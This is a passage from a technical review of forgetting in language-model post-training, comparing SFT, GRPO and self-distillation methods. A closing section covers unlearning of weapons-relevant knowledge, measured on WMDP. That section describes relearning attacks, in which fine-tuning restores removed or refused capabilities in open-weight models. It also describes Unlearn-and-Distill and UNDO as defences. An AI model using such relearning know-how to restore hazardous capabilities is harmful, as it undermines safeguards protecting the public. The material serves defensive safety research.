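In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute RL's lower forgetting to which questions produce updates. If the answers in a GRPO group are all right or all wrong, they all get the same reward and the question causes no update. SFT pushes the model toward the example answer even when that answer is far from anything the model would write.

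Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, was trained on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. On MMMU, a general test with images, SFT lowered the score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while GRPO raised it to 54.2%.

Their comparison favours RL because the SFT learning rate was ten times the RL rate and because RL learned much less on some tasks. On questions about pathology images, for example, the SFT model reached 62.2% and the GRPO model 41.3%. Removing the KL penalty barely changed average accuracy on the seven tasks, but training became unstable and needed restarts. The penalty did preserve some capability, because without it the model's score on a test of object hallucination fell by 12.4 points when the model reasoned before answering.

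The evidence for selective updates is weaker. Lai and colleagues show that training on questions the model never answers correctly eventually lowers its accuracy on the new task, but that is not forgetting. When they removed such questions before training, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, although their explanation implies that those questions should have made little difference. Shenfeld and colleagues interpret this explanation as a claim about wrong answers, while Chen and colleagues interpret it as a claim about how GRPO scores answers. Both groups report experimental evidence against it.

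Those experiments don't rule out selective updates, because on-policy training is selective even without GRPO's comparison with the group. If a question has one right answer, to which the model gives probability p, SFT on that answer raises its logit with a gradient of size 1 − p. In plain RL the expected gradient is p(1 − p), because the model is rewarded only when it produces the answer. The model therefore learns little in RL from a question it almost never gets right. The extra factor of p is the same weight that Lin and colleagues' Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting applies in SFT at τ = 1. Selective updates are therefore at least partly a consequence of on-policy data, so the two explanations overlap.

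*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds evidence for this view from SFT itself. It traces most forgetting to "confident conflicts", which are tokens where the model confidently predicts something other than the label. Leaving them out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on its benchmarks. A model's own answers contain few such tokens because it rarely generates tokens to which it assigns very low probability.

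### Correlation and cause

Shenfeld and colleagues say that forgetting is determined by the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. They call this relationship an empirical law but say they have no mechanism for it. If KL were the cause, two models at the same distance from the original should forget about equally, whatever the method or task. Chen and colleagues measured forward KL for their smaller models, and the results often contradict this prediction.

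| Model, task and method | Forward KL from the original | Drop on other tasks, points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU, Self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU, SFT | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval, SFT | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU, Self-SFT | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU, SFT | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown, GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL from the original model and forgetting was 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation. GRPO had the smallest KL and the smallest drop for every model and task. But on MMLU, Self-SFT stayed closer to the original model than ordinary SFT did and forgot more. Comparisons between tasks are less reliable because the KL values are probably totals over whole answers, so longer answers would have larger values. Chen and colleagues also estimated KL from only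 100 examples.

Two other studies found exceptions, though neither is strong evidence on its own. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues report an RL model that kept more of its old abilities than an SFT model despite a larger KL. However, they measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one, and their RL run started from the SFT model. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports two models that had moved almost equally far from the original by another measure of distance, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

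*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a reason for such exceptions. It proves that the reward lost on an old task has an upper bound that depends on the KL from the old model on that task's text. The KL on new-task text limits forgetting only when the two kinds of text are similar enough. Li and Hoiem's experiment with digits fits this explanation, since keeping the old outputs steady on digits did little to protect the network's accuracy on photographs.

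Most of these results fit a more modest reading: training that moves a model a long way on the new task usually changes weights that other tasks share, so KL and forgetting tend to rise together. This also makes the finding about learning rates less surprising, since smaller steps usually leave a model closer to the original, whoever wrote the training answers. A developer can therefore use KL on the new task to compare checkpoints of one model on one task without any old data, but a small KL does not guarantee that the model's other abilities have survived.

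## Learning a new task from the model's own outputs

Output matching can teach a model something new only when the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's. A separate teacher must share the student's vocabulary and have accessible output probabilities, and often no such model can do the task. Self-distillation instead uses the same model as the teacher, with an example answer added to the teacher's prompt. The student learns to give similar probabilities without the example in its own prompt.

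In the weather example, the original model gives "sunny" 0.7, "cloudy" 0.2 and "cold" 0.1. If the example answer has "cloudy" at this point, SFT trains the model toward (0, 1, 0). With the example in its context, the original model might give (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). This target also makes "cloudy" the most likely word, but its reverse KL from the original is only 0.40 nats, compared with 1.61 for the SFT target.

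### How Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning works

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, built a training method on this idea and called it Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT). It uses the same data as SFT, questions with example answers (demonstrations), and repeats four steps:

1. The student receives only the question and writes one answer.
2. The teacher receives the question, the demonstration and an instruction to respond in its own way, with its reasoning. It then assigns next-token probabilities at every position of the student's answer, without writing anything itself.
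3. A training step moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at each position.
4. The teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way toward the student's, between 1% and 5%.

Let x be the question, c the demonstration and y an answer. The method's derivation minimises the reverse KL

KL(student ‖ teacher) = average over the student's answers of log [ p(y | x) / p(y | x, c) ]

The derivation starts from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. As the previous section showed, the best distribution under such a penalty is the current one multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), where r is the reward. Turning that formula around gives the reward as the logarithm of the best distribution over the current one, apart from constants. Nobody knows the best distribution, so Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model approximates it after reading the demonstration. The reward is then

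r(y) = log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x)

An answer gets a high reward if the model is more likely to give it with the demonstration in its prompt than without. Maximising this reward has the same gradient as minimising the reverse KL, so SDFT amounts to reinforcement learning without a hand-written reward.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL worked best in practice. They computed it token by token on text the student generated, so training was still on-policy, but the derivation doesn't cover this version.

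SDFT assumes that the teacher can solve the task while staying close to the original model. On ToolAlpaca, a set of requests that call for software tools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems by itself and 100% after reading the demonstration. The perfect score is not surprising, since the demonstration contains the right tool call. Shenfeld and colleagues also read 50 of the teacher's responses and found the reasoning valid in every one. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the original model, while a model trained with SFT was 1.26 nats away. The 0.68 figure is the teacher's distance before any training, not the SDFT student's distance afterward.

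### Learning and forgetting with SDFT

Shenfeld and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model separately on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning. The table gives accuracy on each new task and the average over six older tests, in per cent.

| | Chemistry, new / old | Tool use, new / old | Medicine, new / old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
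| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT learned more than SFT on all three tasks, and its average score on the old tests fell by at most one point. However, after the chemistry training, the model's IFEval score fell from 74.3% to 66.8% with SDFT and to 35.3% with SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some forgetting remains.

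They chose the settings for each method by accuracy on the new task alone, and the lowest learning rate they tried was 5×10⁻⁶. Joshi and colleagues showed that choosing settings this way can make SFT forget much more than necessary. Better settings would probably narrow the gap between SFT and SDFT on the old tests, but the choice of settings is less likely to explain why SDFT also learned more.

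In another experiment, a single model learned the three tasks in sequence. With SDFT, it kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with SFT it lost much of each skill once training on the next task began.

SDFT can also teach facts. Shenfeld and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended, and generated questions and answers from them. The teacher saw both the article and the answer. Under strict grading, which required a response to get every detail right, SDFT scored 89% and SFT scored 80%. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98% and SFT scored 80%. Training on the articles' text alone gave a strict score of only 9%. When the teacher saw the article without the answer, SDFT's strict score fell to 75%.

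For models that reason at length before answering, SFT on short answers can be worse than no training. Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, scored 31.2% on the medical questions. SFT on answers without reasoning lowered this to 23.5% and cut the average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. SDFT used the same data and raised the score to 43.7%, with responses averaging 4,180 tokens. Its teacher was given the short answer but still reasoned as the model usually does, so SDFT did not train the student to stop reasoning.

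To test whether the good teacher alone was enough, Shenfeld and colleagues had it write answers to the tool-use questions in advance. They trained one student on those answers with SFT and another to match the teacher's full probabilities on them. Both did better than ordinary SFT but worse than SDFT, so training on the student's own current text helped beyond what the teacher's probabilities provided.

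### Costs and limits of SDFT

SDFT is slower than SFT because it generates an answer at every step. It needed about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time. GRPO uses more computation for generation than SDFT because it generates a group of answers per question.

SDFT also relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned less from SDFT than from SFT. The 7-billion-parameter model gained four points more from SDFT than from SFT, and the 14-billion-parameter model gained seven points more.

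Sometimes the student picks up phrases that make sense only for the teacher. It may begin an answer with "Based on the text..." when its prompt contains no such text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed this by ignoring the loss on the first few tokens, which they call a heuristic fix. They also found it difficult to use SDFT for large changes of style, such as turning a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning. The teacher is still the same model with an example added to its prompt, and the example may not change its behavior enough.

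### Distilling a model back toward its earlier self

Another method is to train the model on the new task in the ordinary way, then use its own outputs to restore the capabilities it lost. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes how the company did this with an internal assistant. The assistant had to know the company's documents and still follow instructions as well as Qwen3-8B, the model it started from.

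Training on the documents alone taught the model the facts but badly damaged its instruction-following. The engineers then mixed in general chat prompts with answers from Qwen3-8B itself, which reduced the damage. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B helped less, and no mixture fully preserved the IFEval score. Training with LoRA taught the model fewer facts and still caused forgetting.

For the repair, the fine-tuned model wrote answers to the chat prompts, and the original Qwen3-8B served as the teacher. Each token's reward was

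log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token)

whose average over the student's tokens is the negative of the reverse KL. The company documents played no part in this stage.

| Stage | Questions on company documents, % | IFEval, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After training on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41 | 83 |

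The repair recovered four of the six points lost on IFEval, and the score on company documents also rose. The teacher had not been trained on the documents, so training the model to match it on questions about them would presumably have erased the new facts. Thinking Machines avoided this by using unrelated prompts, since the loss itself did not protect the facts.

The table also shows repair only from modest damage, since Thinking Machines gives no result for distilling the model that had fallen to 45%. Shenfeld and colleagues tried the same repair on models that SFT had damaged more. After chemistry training, the repair raised IFEval from 35.3% to 52.9%, still far below the original 74.3%. After tool-use training, it brought the average on old tests back to 63.7%, within two points of the original. A developer who plans to repair a model later still has reason to limit the initial damage.

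Thinking Machines also tested whether SFT can preserve a model's capabilities when it uses the model's own answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on unedited answers sampled from that same model. Although samples from a model match its distribution exactly on average, the model's IFEval score fell at any learning rate high enough to be practical.

They explain that every finite batch differs slightly from the full distribution. The first batch moves the model a little, so the saved answers then come from a slightly different model than the one being trained. The weather example showed the same effect with single sampled labels. In on-policy distillation, by contrast, the reward for every token is exactly zero when student and teacher agree, whichever tokens the student samples. The student also generates new answers as it changes, and training keeps moving it back toward the fixed teacher.

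This result doesn't make a model's own answers useless as SFT data, since they limited forgetting well in Shi and colleagues' short runs.

Scoring every token also speeds up learning. Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach the starting model, which matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps.

### Forgetting over a sequence of tasks

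A model that learns a new task quickly can also forget earlier ones quickly. *Denser ≠ Better* (July 2026) tests self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a method closely related to SDFT in which the teacher sees a correct solution or feedback such as an error message. The researchers used either SDPO or GRPO to train models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, one after another.

SDPO learned more than GRPO at first. With a frozen teacher, it raised the competition mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO, and it was also ahead after the science stage. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had dropped to 34.4%, and its tool use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the original model. Its logic and general knowledge scores were also below their original levels. A version whose teacher moved 5% of the way toward the student at each step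 fell to near zero after the third task. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

Some scores fell after training on the first task alone. Training on mathematics using SDPO with a frozen teacher lowered the score on logic puzzles from 81.6% to 74.5%, while GRPO lowered it only to 80.8%. Scores fell most on tasks moderately similar to the training data, and mostly rose on very similar and very different tasks. GPQA scores fell after SDPO training on any of the four subjects.

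These results contradict the idea that training on a model's own text is enough to prevent forgetting. *RL's Razor* found that reinforcement learning tends toward the solution closest to the original model, but a teacher that has read one solution favours its wording and method over those of other correct solutions. In the previous section's three-answer example, a teacher that had seen the third answer could lead a student to give that answer nearly always. The student would then be far from the solution closest to the original model, even though it wrote all the training text.

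The experiment tests SDPO, not SDFT, so it doesn't directly overturn the earlier results. In their three-task sequence, Shenfeld and colleagues compared SDFT with SFT, not with GRPO. The two studies support using self-distillation in place of SFT, but they give little support for using it in place of reinforcement learning when a reliable reward is available and many tasks will follow.

### Fixed and moving teachers

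The collapse with a fast-moving teacher comes from a feedback loop. Suppose the original model begins one answer in five with a stock phrase (odds of 1 to 4), and reading a demonstration doubles those odds. A fixed teacher gives odds of 1 to 2, so a student that matches it will use the phrase in a third of its answers. If the teacher then copies the student, the demonstration doubles the odds again, to 1 to 1, then 2 to 1. After five doublings in total, the odds are 8 to 1, and the phrase opens 89% of answers.

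The same loop also strengthens useful behaviour, so a teacher that is updated during training can teach more than a fixed one. A demonstration should have less effect once the student knows its content, but the loop may keep reinforcing a verbal habit or a formatting quirk.

In most of these methods the teacher moves as an exponential moving average,

new teacher weights = (1 − α) × old teacher weights + α × student weights

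After 100 steps, the original weights still make up 37% of the teacher at α = 1%, but only 0.6% at α = 5%, where the teacher provides hardly any link to the original model.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that a frozen teacher gave stable training but taught less, because it didn't reflect what the student had learned. Using the current student as the teacher made training unstable, and using the moving average worked best. *Denser ≠ Better* reports no single best rate for SDPO. After mathematics training, α = 1% gave the best overall results and 5% the worst, but the frozen teacher was best on tool use.

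It proposes copying the student's weights into the teacher every ten steps and keeping the teacher fixed in between. After mathematics training, this averaged 72.9% on five tests, compared with 71.9% for a frozen teacher and 65.3% for a teacher updated at every step by a 5% moving average. A partial copy every ten steps, which updated the teacher by the same amount overall as the 5% average, scored 71.8%. Updating the teacher at every step therefore did more harm than keeping its weights recent. The models were trained on only one subject, so these results don't show that the remedy prevents collapse when a model is trained on several subjects in sequence.

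Freezing the teacher's weights also does not ensure that the student learns to match the original model's outputs. Thinking Machines' teacher received the same prompt as the student, so a perfect match would have restored the original behaviour on those prompts. SDPO's frozen teacher was also given a solution, so its target was fixed but differed from the original model's distribution on the prompt alone. The student forgot a good deal while training to match it.

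### Loss of long reasoning in thinking models

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of loss in thinking models. These models write long drafts in which they try an approach, check the work and sometimes switch to another approach. The Princeton team trained five of them, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, using a teacher that was given the full solution. All five got worse on three sets of competition problems. The largest drop was 6.4 points, in Qwen3-1.7B, and the smallest was 0.8, in an OLMo model.

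Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B point to the solution in the teacher's prompt as the cause.

| Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Average on three competitions, % |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, problem only | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, problem and solution | 35.0 |
| The same model, problem and solution | 30.8 |

All three trained students generated their own training answers, which the team cut off at 4,096 tokens. The short limit can't be the whole explanation, because the student improved under the same limit when its teacher saw only the problem.

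The losses appeared only in tests that allowed long answers. When answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. When the limit was above 32,000, they wrote much shorter answers than the originals and mostly did worse.

Showing the teacher the solution can lead the student to express less doubt. Kaur and colleagues scored the same student text with and without the solution in the teacher's prompt. Without it, the teacher tended to favor words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often come before a correction. With it, the teacher made those words less likely, even in an attempt that went on to reach the right answer. After training with the larger teacher that had seen the solution, the student used "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens, down from 3.9. The rate barely changed when the teacher had not seen the solution. Kaur and colleagues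 note that this pattern doesn't prove what caused the drop in accuracy.

Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution, but produced smaller gains on short answers. Turning off the reasoning drafts during training kept Qwen3-4B's average at 59.0%, compared with 59.1% originally. Kaur and colleagues offer no complete solution, but they mention that a recent version of one self-distillation method leaves deliberation words out of the loss to keep training stable.

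These results are compatible with the gain that SDFT produced in Olmo-3-7B-Think. Shenfeld and colleagues tested that model on the medical task, where its responses became 9% shorter, but did not report its results on competition mathematics. A model could well get better at answering medical questions while getting worse at long reasoning.

### Fixes from August to October 2026

One proposed fix addresses student answers too poor for the teacher to correct. To test whether bad text caused the teacher's low accuracy after an untrained student's answers, Yang and colleagues (August 2026) replaced tokens in correct solutions with random ones. The teacher's accuracy fell steadily, from 80.4% with no replacements to 3.8% when every preceding token was random. With real student answers from later in training, accuracy was 20.5% when the first error came early and 82.7% when the answer was nearly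 correct.

Their method, Supervised Distillation Steering, adds ordinary cross-entropy on the reference answer:

loss = mismatch with the teacher on the student's text + α (1 − s) × cross-entropy on the reference answer

Here s is the similarity between the student's answer and the reference, and α, set to 0.2, limits the added term. The student gets strong direct instruction while its answers are far from the reference, and less as they improve. The teacher stays frozen. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B after training on arithmetic with a fixed answer format. The last two columns show results on competition mathematics and school science.

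| | Arithmetic, % | AIME24, % | ARC-Challenge, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.8 | 72.9 | 92.2 |
| SFT | 56.4 | 38.3 | 66.1 |
| GRPO | 55.2 | 61.3 | 90.6 |
| Plain self-distillation | 23.2 | 71.3 | 91.3 |
| Supervised Distillation Steering | 62.4 | 68.0 | 87.8 |

In this study, plain self-distillation preserved more general capabilities than GRPO but learned less than half as much. *Denser ≠ Better* found the reverse: SDPO learned more mathematics than GRPO before it forgot more. The studies may disagree partly because their models learned different amounts, although that can't explain SDPO's collapse.

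For the added term, the student has to predict each reference token from the reference text before it. When Yang and colleagues had the student predict reference tokens after its own mistaken text instead, the AIME24 score fell to 3.3%. Running SFT first and self-distillation afterward gave a score of 35.4%. On tool use, SFT beat the new method with the 1.7-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, and the tests covered only two tasks and one family of models.

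In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (October 2026), Zhu, An and colleagues train the student without using any text it generates. In their method, Gold-Conditioned Distillation, a teacher that has seen the reference answer gives next-token probabilities at each position of that answer, and the student learns to match them with forward KL. This saves the compute needed to generate text and avoids training on poor student answers, but the training data is no longer on-policy.

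They compared it with SFT and SDFT on tool use and on news more recent than the models' training data. For the comparison, they changed SDFT's released code from reverse to forward KL, following a known issue in its repository. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, then the average on five old tests.

| Task and model | Original | SFT | SDFT | Gold-Conditioned Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
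| Tool use, Qwen2.5-3B | 34.0 / 64.4 | 60.8 / 59.7 | 55.7 / 61.7 | 66.3 / 59.7 |
| Tool use, Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.1 / 62.0 | 62.9 / 57.0 | 60.8 / 60.4 | 71.1 / 57.7 |
| Tool use, Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6 / 66.0 | 66.0 / 64.0 | 35.1 / 66.0 | 67.0 / 64.8 |
| News, Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5 / 64.4 | 36.8 / 57.4 | 10.3 / 59.7 | 38.0 / 57.9 |
| News, Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.0 / 62.0 | 35.5 / 54.7 | 7.8 / 57.6 | 38.8 / 54.4 |
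| News, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 / 66.0 | 48.3 / 60.5 | 5.8 / 65.1 | 45.8 / 61.9 |

Gold-Conditioned Distillation usually learned more than SFT but forgot nearly as much. SDFT kept more of the old abilities in all six rows, often because it had learned so little. The most useful row is tool use with Qwen3-4B-Base, where SDFT and SFT learned about equally well and SDFT kept 3.4 points more. This result suggests that the student's own text preserves abilities better than the teacher's softer probabilities do. The learning rates were high, at 5×10⁻⁵ for the two Qwen models, so all three methods might forget less at lower rates.

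SDFT's scores of 6% to 10% on news seem inconsistent with the 89% that Shenfeld and colleagues reported for new facts. Zhu and colleagues tried several learning rates for SDFT and gained little. A more likely reason is that the teacher was given only a short answer for the news questions, whereas for Shenfeld and colleagues' disaster questions it was given a whole article as well as the answer. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that a teacher given only the answer was weak. Their questions also covered just nine disasters, so each fact could come up many times in training.

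Zhu and colleagues also tested two choices that recur in these methods. With Qwen2.5-3B, replacing forward KL with reverse KL cut news accuracy from 38% to 11%, perhaps because reverse KL does little to make a student use words it almost never produces. When they replaced the teacher with a copy of the student after every step, tool-use accuracy fell to zero, although the training text was fixed. Feedback between teacher and student can therefore ruin a model even when the student writes none of the text.

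They also tried the simplest way to combine the two targets, which was to add a KL penalty to SFT that keeps the model close to the original model on the reference answers. With a weak penalty, results on the news questions were similar to those of plain SFT. With a stronger one, the model learned fewer of the new facts. The original model gives those facts almost no probability, so the penalty discourages the model from learning them.

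## Unlearning followed by distillation as a way to remove a capability

Developers sometimes want to remove a capability from a model. A model trained on much of the public web can pick up knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. If the developer publishes the weights, training the model to refuse dangerous requests is not enough, because anyone can fine-tune it to comply. The developer has to remove the capability in a way that lasts through later training and preserves the model's other capabilities.

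Unlearning methods usually start from a retain set and a *forget set*, which contains examples of the unwanted ability. Researchers test the result with a relearning attack, in which they fine-tune the modified model, often on text like the forget set, and measure how quickly the ability returns. The usual benchmark for dangerous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity on which random guessing scores 25%.

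Common unlearning methods do badly against attacks that train the model further. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to disfavour the forbidden answers. After NPO, the model scored 26% on the biology questions, but three passes of relearning raised the score to 51%, and relearning on 60 examples raised it to 63%. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities after unlearning with another method, RMU.

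The attacker benefits from the same effect that let developers restore useful abilities after ordinary fine-tuning.

### How unlearning methods protect other capabilities

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses three unlearning methods, each of which minimises the sum of a forgetting term and a retention term.

| Method | Forgetting term | Retention term |
|---|---|---|
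| GradDiff (gradient difference) | Cross-entropy on the forget set, with its sign reversed | Cross-entropy on the retain set |
| MaxEnt (maximising entropy) | KL divergence between the model's outputs and a uniform distribution | Cross-entropy on the retain set |
| RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) | Squared distance between the model's activations and a random direction | Squared distance from the original model's activations on the retain set |

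The retention term in GradDiff and MaxEnt is a task-specific loss, which trains the model to predict the retained text without comparing it to the original model. RMU's retention term does compare the two models, but it matches their activations at chosen layers instead of their output probabilities. For their WMDP experiments, Lee and colleagues replaced MaxEnt's retention term with a KL divergence from the original model, which matches output probabilities.

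They first tried the methods on a small model that had learned English and Korean, with the aim of removing its Korean. The table gives the cross-entropy in nats on each language. For RMU, it shows the results at the lowest learning rate they tried.

| | English (keep) | Korean (remove) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.94 | 3.47 |
| GradDiff | 5.08 | 35.1 |
| MaxEnt | 4.99 | 12.4 |
| RMU | 5.46 | 7.3 |

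A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would have a loss of 12.5 nats, so MaxEnt came very close to the uniform predictions it is designed to produce. GradDiff's loss of 35 nats means that the model gives the correct Korean token almost no probability, far less than uniform guessing would. To avoid the correct token this way, the model has to recognise it.

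The comparison can't show which retention term is best, because the forgetting terms differ too. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) reports results for some methods with and without a retention term, using the chat model Zephyr-7B and the biology part of WMDP. Gradient ascent is GradDiff without its retention term.

| Method | WMDP biology, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 58.1 |
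| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 25.3 |
| Gradient ascent, with KL from the original on retained text | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| RMU, forgetting term only | 25.8 | 25.5 |
| RMU, with retained text | 31.9 | 57.2 |

Without a retention term, both methods reduced the model to guessing on everything. With output matching on the retain set, gradient ascent preserved nearly all of the MMLU score but also the dangerous knowledge. RMU reduced the dangerous knowledge without a similar loss on MMLU. Some of the weaker results probably reflect poor tuning. For example, Zhong and colleagues' NPO runs barely lowered the biology score, while *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reported near-chance accuracy with NPO.

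A retention term can also undo the forgetting during training. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports this for Circuit Breakers, another method that works on internal representations. The model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell at first and then abruptly recovered.

### Matching a model that never learned the capability

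Better tuning might fix these problems, so Lee and colleagues asked what would happen if unlearning worked perfectly. A perfectly unlearned model would give the same outputs as an *oracle*, a model that never saw the unwanted material. Nobody has an oracle for a real chatbot, but the researchers could build oracles by training small models from scratch.

The original language model had 100 million parameters and was trained on one billion tokens of English and one billion of Korean. The oracle had the same architecture but was trained only on the English. In a second setting, a 300-million-parameter model was trained on all four arithmetic operations, and its oracle only on addition and subtraction.

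They then trained two students to match the oracle's next-token probabilities, using forward KL on both the wanted and the unwanted kinds of text. One student started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. The KL divergence fell to nearly zero for both students.

Finally, they attacked both students and the oracle with 500 steps of fine-tuning on the unwanted material, about eight million tokens for Korean. They tried ten learning rates and used the attacker's best result at each point. The student that started from the original weights relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the oracle, while the student that started from random weights relearned at about the same speed as the oracle.

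A model with two weights can show how this happens. Let its output be s × w, where w represents the stored ability and s the connection that puts it to use. The attacker trains the output toward 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. A suppressed model might start with s = 0 and w = 1, giving an output of 0, and a fresh model with s = w = 0.1, giving an output of 0.01. Their outputs are almost the same, but the gradient on s is proportional to w, so the suppressed model passes an output of 0.5 after six steps, while the fresh model needs 24.

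This is the clearest evidence so far that training a model to match outputs doesn't determine how it works internally. An attacker can exploit whatever capability remains, even when the outputs are right on every text the developer checks. Lowering the KL divergence further wouldn't help much, since it was already close to zero on the forget set.

The models were very weak, however. An English loss of 4.94 nats corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 140. The experiment shows that near-perfect output matching can leave an ability easy to restore, but the gap in relearning speed could be larger or smaller in a capable model.

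### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

If a randomly initialised student distilled from an oracle is hard to attack, one distilled from an unlearned model might be too. In Lee and colleagues' method, Unlearn-and-Distill, the developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method to the original model, then trains a randomly initialised model to match the unlearned model's outputs, using forward KL on the original training text.

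In both settings and with all three unlearning methods, the distilled model relearned the ability more slowly than the unlearned model it was distilled from. In some cases, it was nearly as slow as the oracle. The oracle's relearning speed is the practical limit for any removal method, because an attacker with enough data can still train the ability into a model from scratch.

The result depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. In arithmetic, MaxEnt left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%, and the student of the RMU model was noticeably easier to attack. If a teacher's probabilities still contain traces of an ability, the student can learn from them.

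Removing the dangerous text from the distillation data would not necessarily stop the student from learning its contents from the teacher. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found that students could recover facts from a teacher's probabilities even when those facts were missing from the students' training data. Most of its experiments used small networks, with one test on a language model. In a preliminary experiment, members of Lee's team made a small model unlearn children's stories involving trees and then distilled it, but the student was still vulnerable to relearning.

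Distillation also can't restore what the teacher lost in unlearning. The original arithmetic model scored 87.5% on addition and subtraction, so the MaxEnt teacher had lost eight points before distillation began.

Starting the student from random weights makes the method robust but compute-intensive. A student that starts from the original weights needs little training to keep its useful capabilities, but it also keeps most of what an attacker needs to restore the dangerous one. Random weights remove that risk, but the student then has to learn every useful capability again from the teacher's outputs. Lee and colleagues trained the distilled models for as many steps as pretraining had taken.

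The method needs much less labelling than training a clean model from scratch, which requires a developer to find the dangerous material throughout the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues' unlearning step needed labels on less than 0.01% of that data, and the distillation step used unlabelled text.

### UNDO and the price of robustness

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it. They call this method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The unlearned model serves as the teacher, and the student starts from

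θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

where θ_suppressed stands for the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 to 1, and β scales the noise. At α = 0 the student is a copy of the teacher. At α = β = 1 it is a new random network, which gives Unlearn-and-Distill.

If a weight is 0.5 and the noise value is 0.2, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight. In the experiments, too, α had much more effect than β, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

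Distillation then continued until the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained ability or had used the whole pretraining dataset once. Larger values of α made the student more resistant to attack and slower to repair. On Korean, the improvement in resistance was visible at α = 0.2 and grew roughly in line with compute. On arithmetic, it became meaningful only from about α = 0.55.

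At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. Lee and colleagues put its compute, measured in training steps, at 60% to 80% of that needed for such retraining. But a distillation step also requires the teacher to process the text, which adds roughly a third to the compute when teacher and student are the same size. With equal batches, UNDO would then use roughly 80% to 107% of the compute of full retraining. At least half of the compute saving would disappear, but UNDO would still need fewer labels.

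The 95% threshold also allows a loss from distillation on top of the loss from unlearning. In arithmetic, unlearning had lowered the teacher's score from 87.5% to 79.5% on the operations it was supposed to keep. A student could stop at 95% of that, or 75.5%, and still count as fully repaired. That is 12 points below the original score, a drop developers would probably notice if their users relied on those operations.

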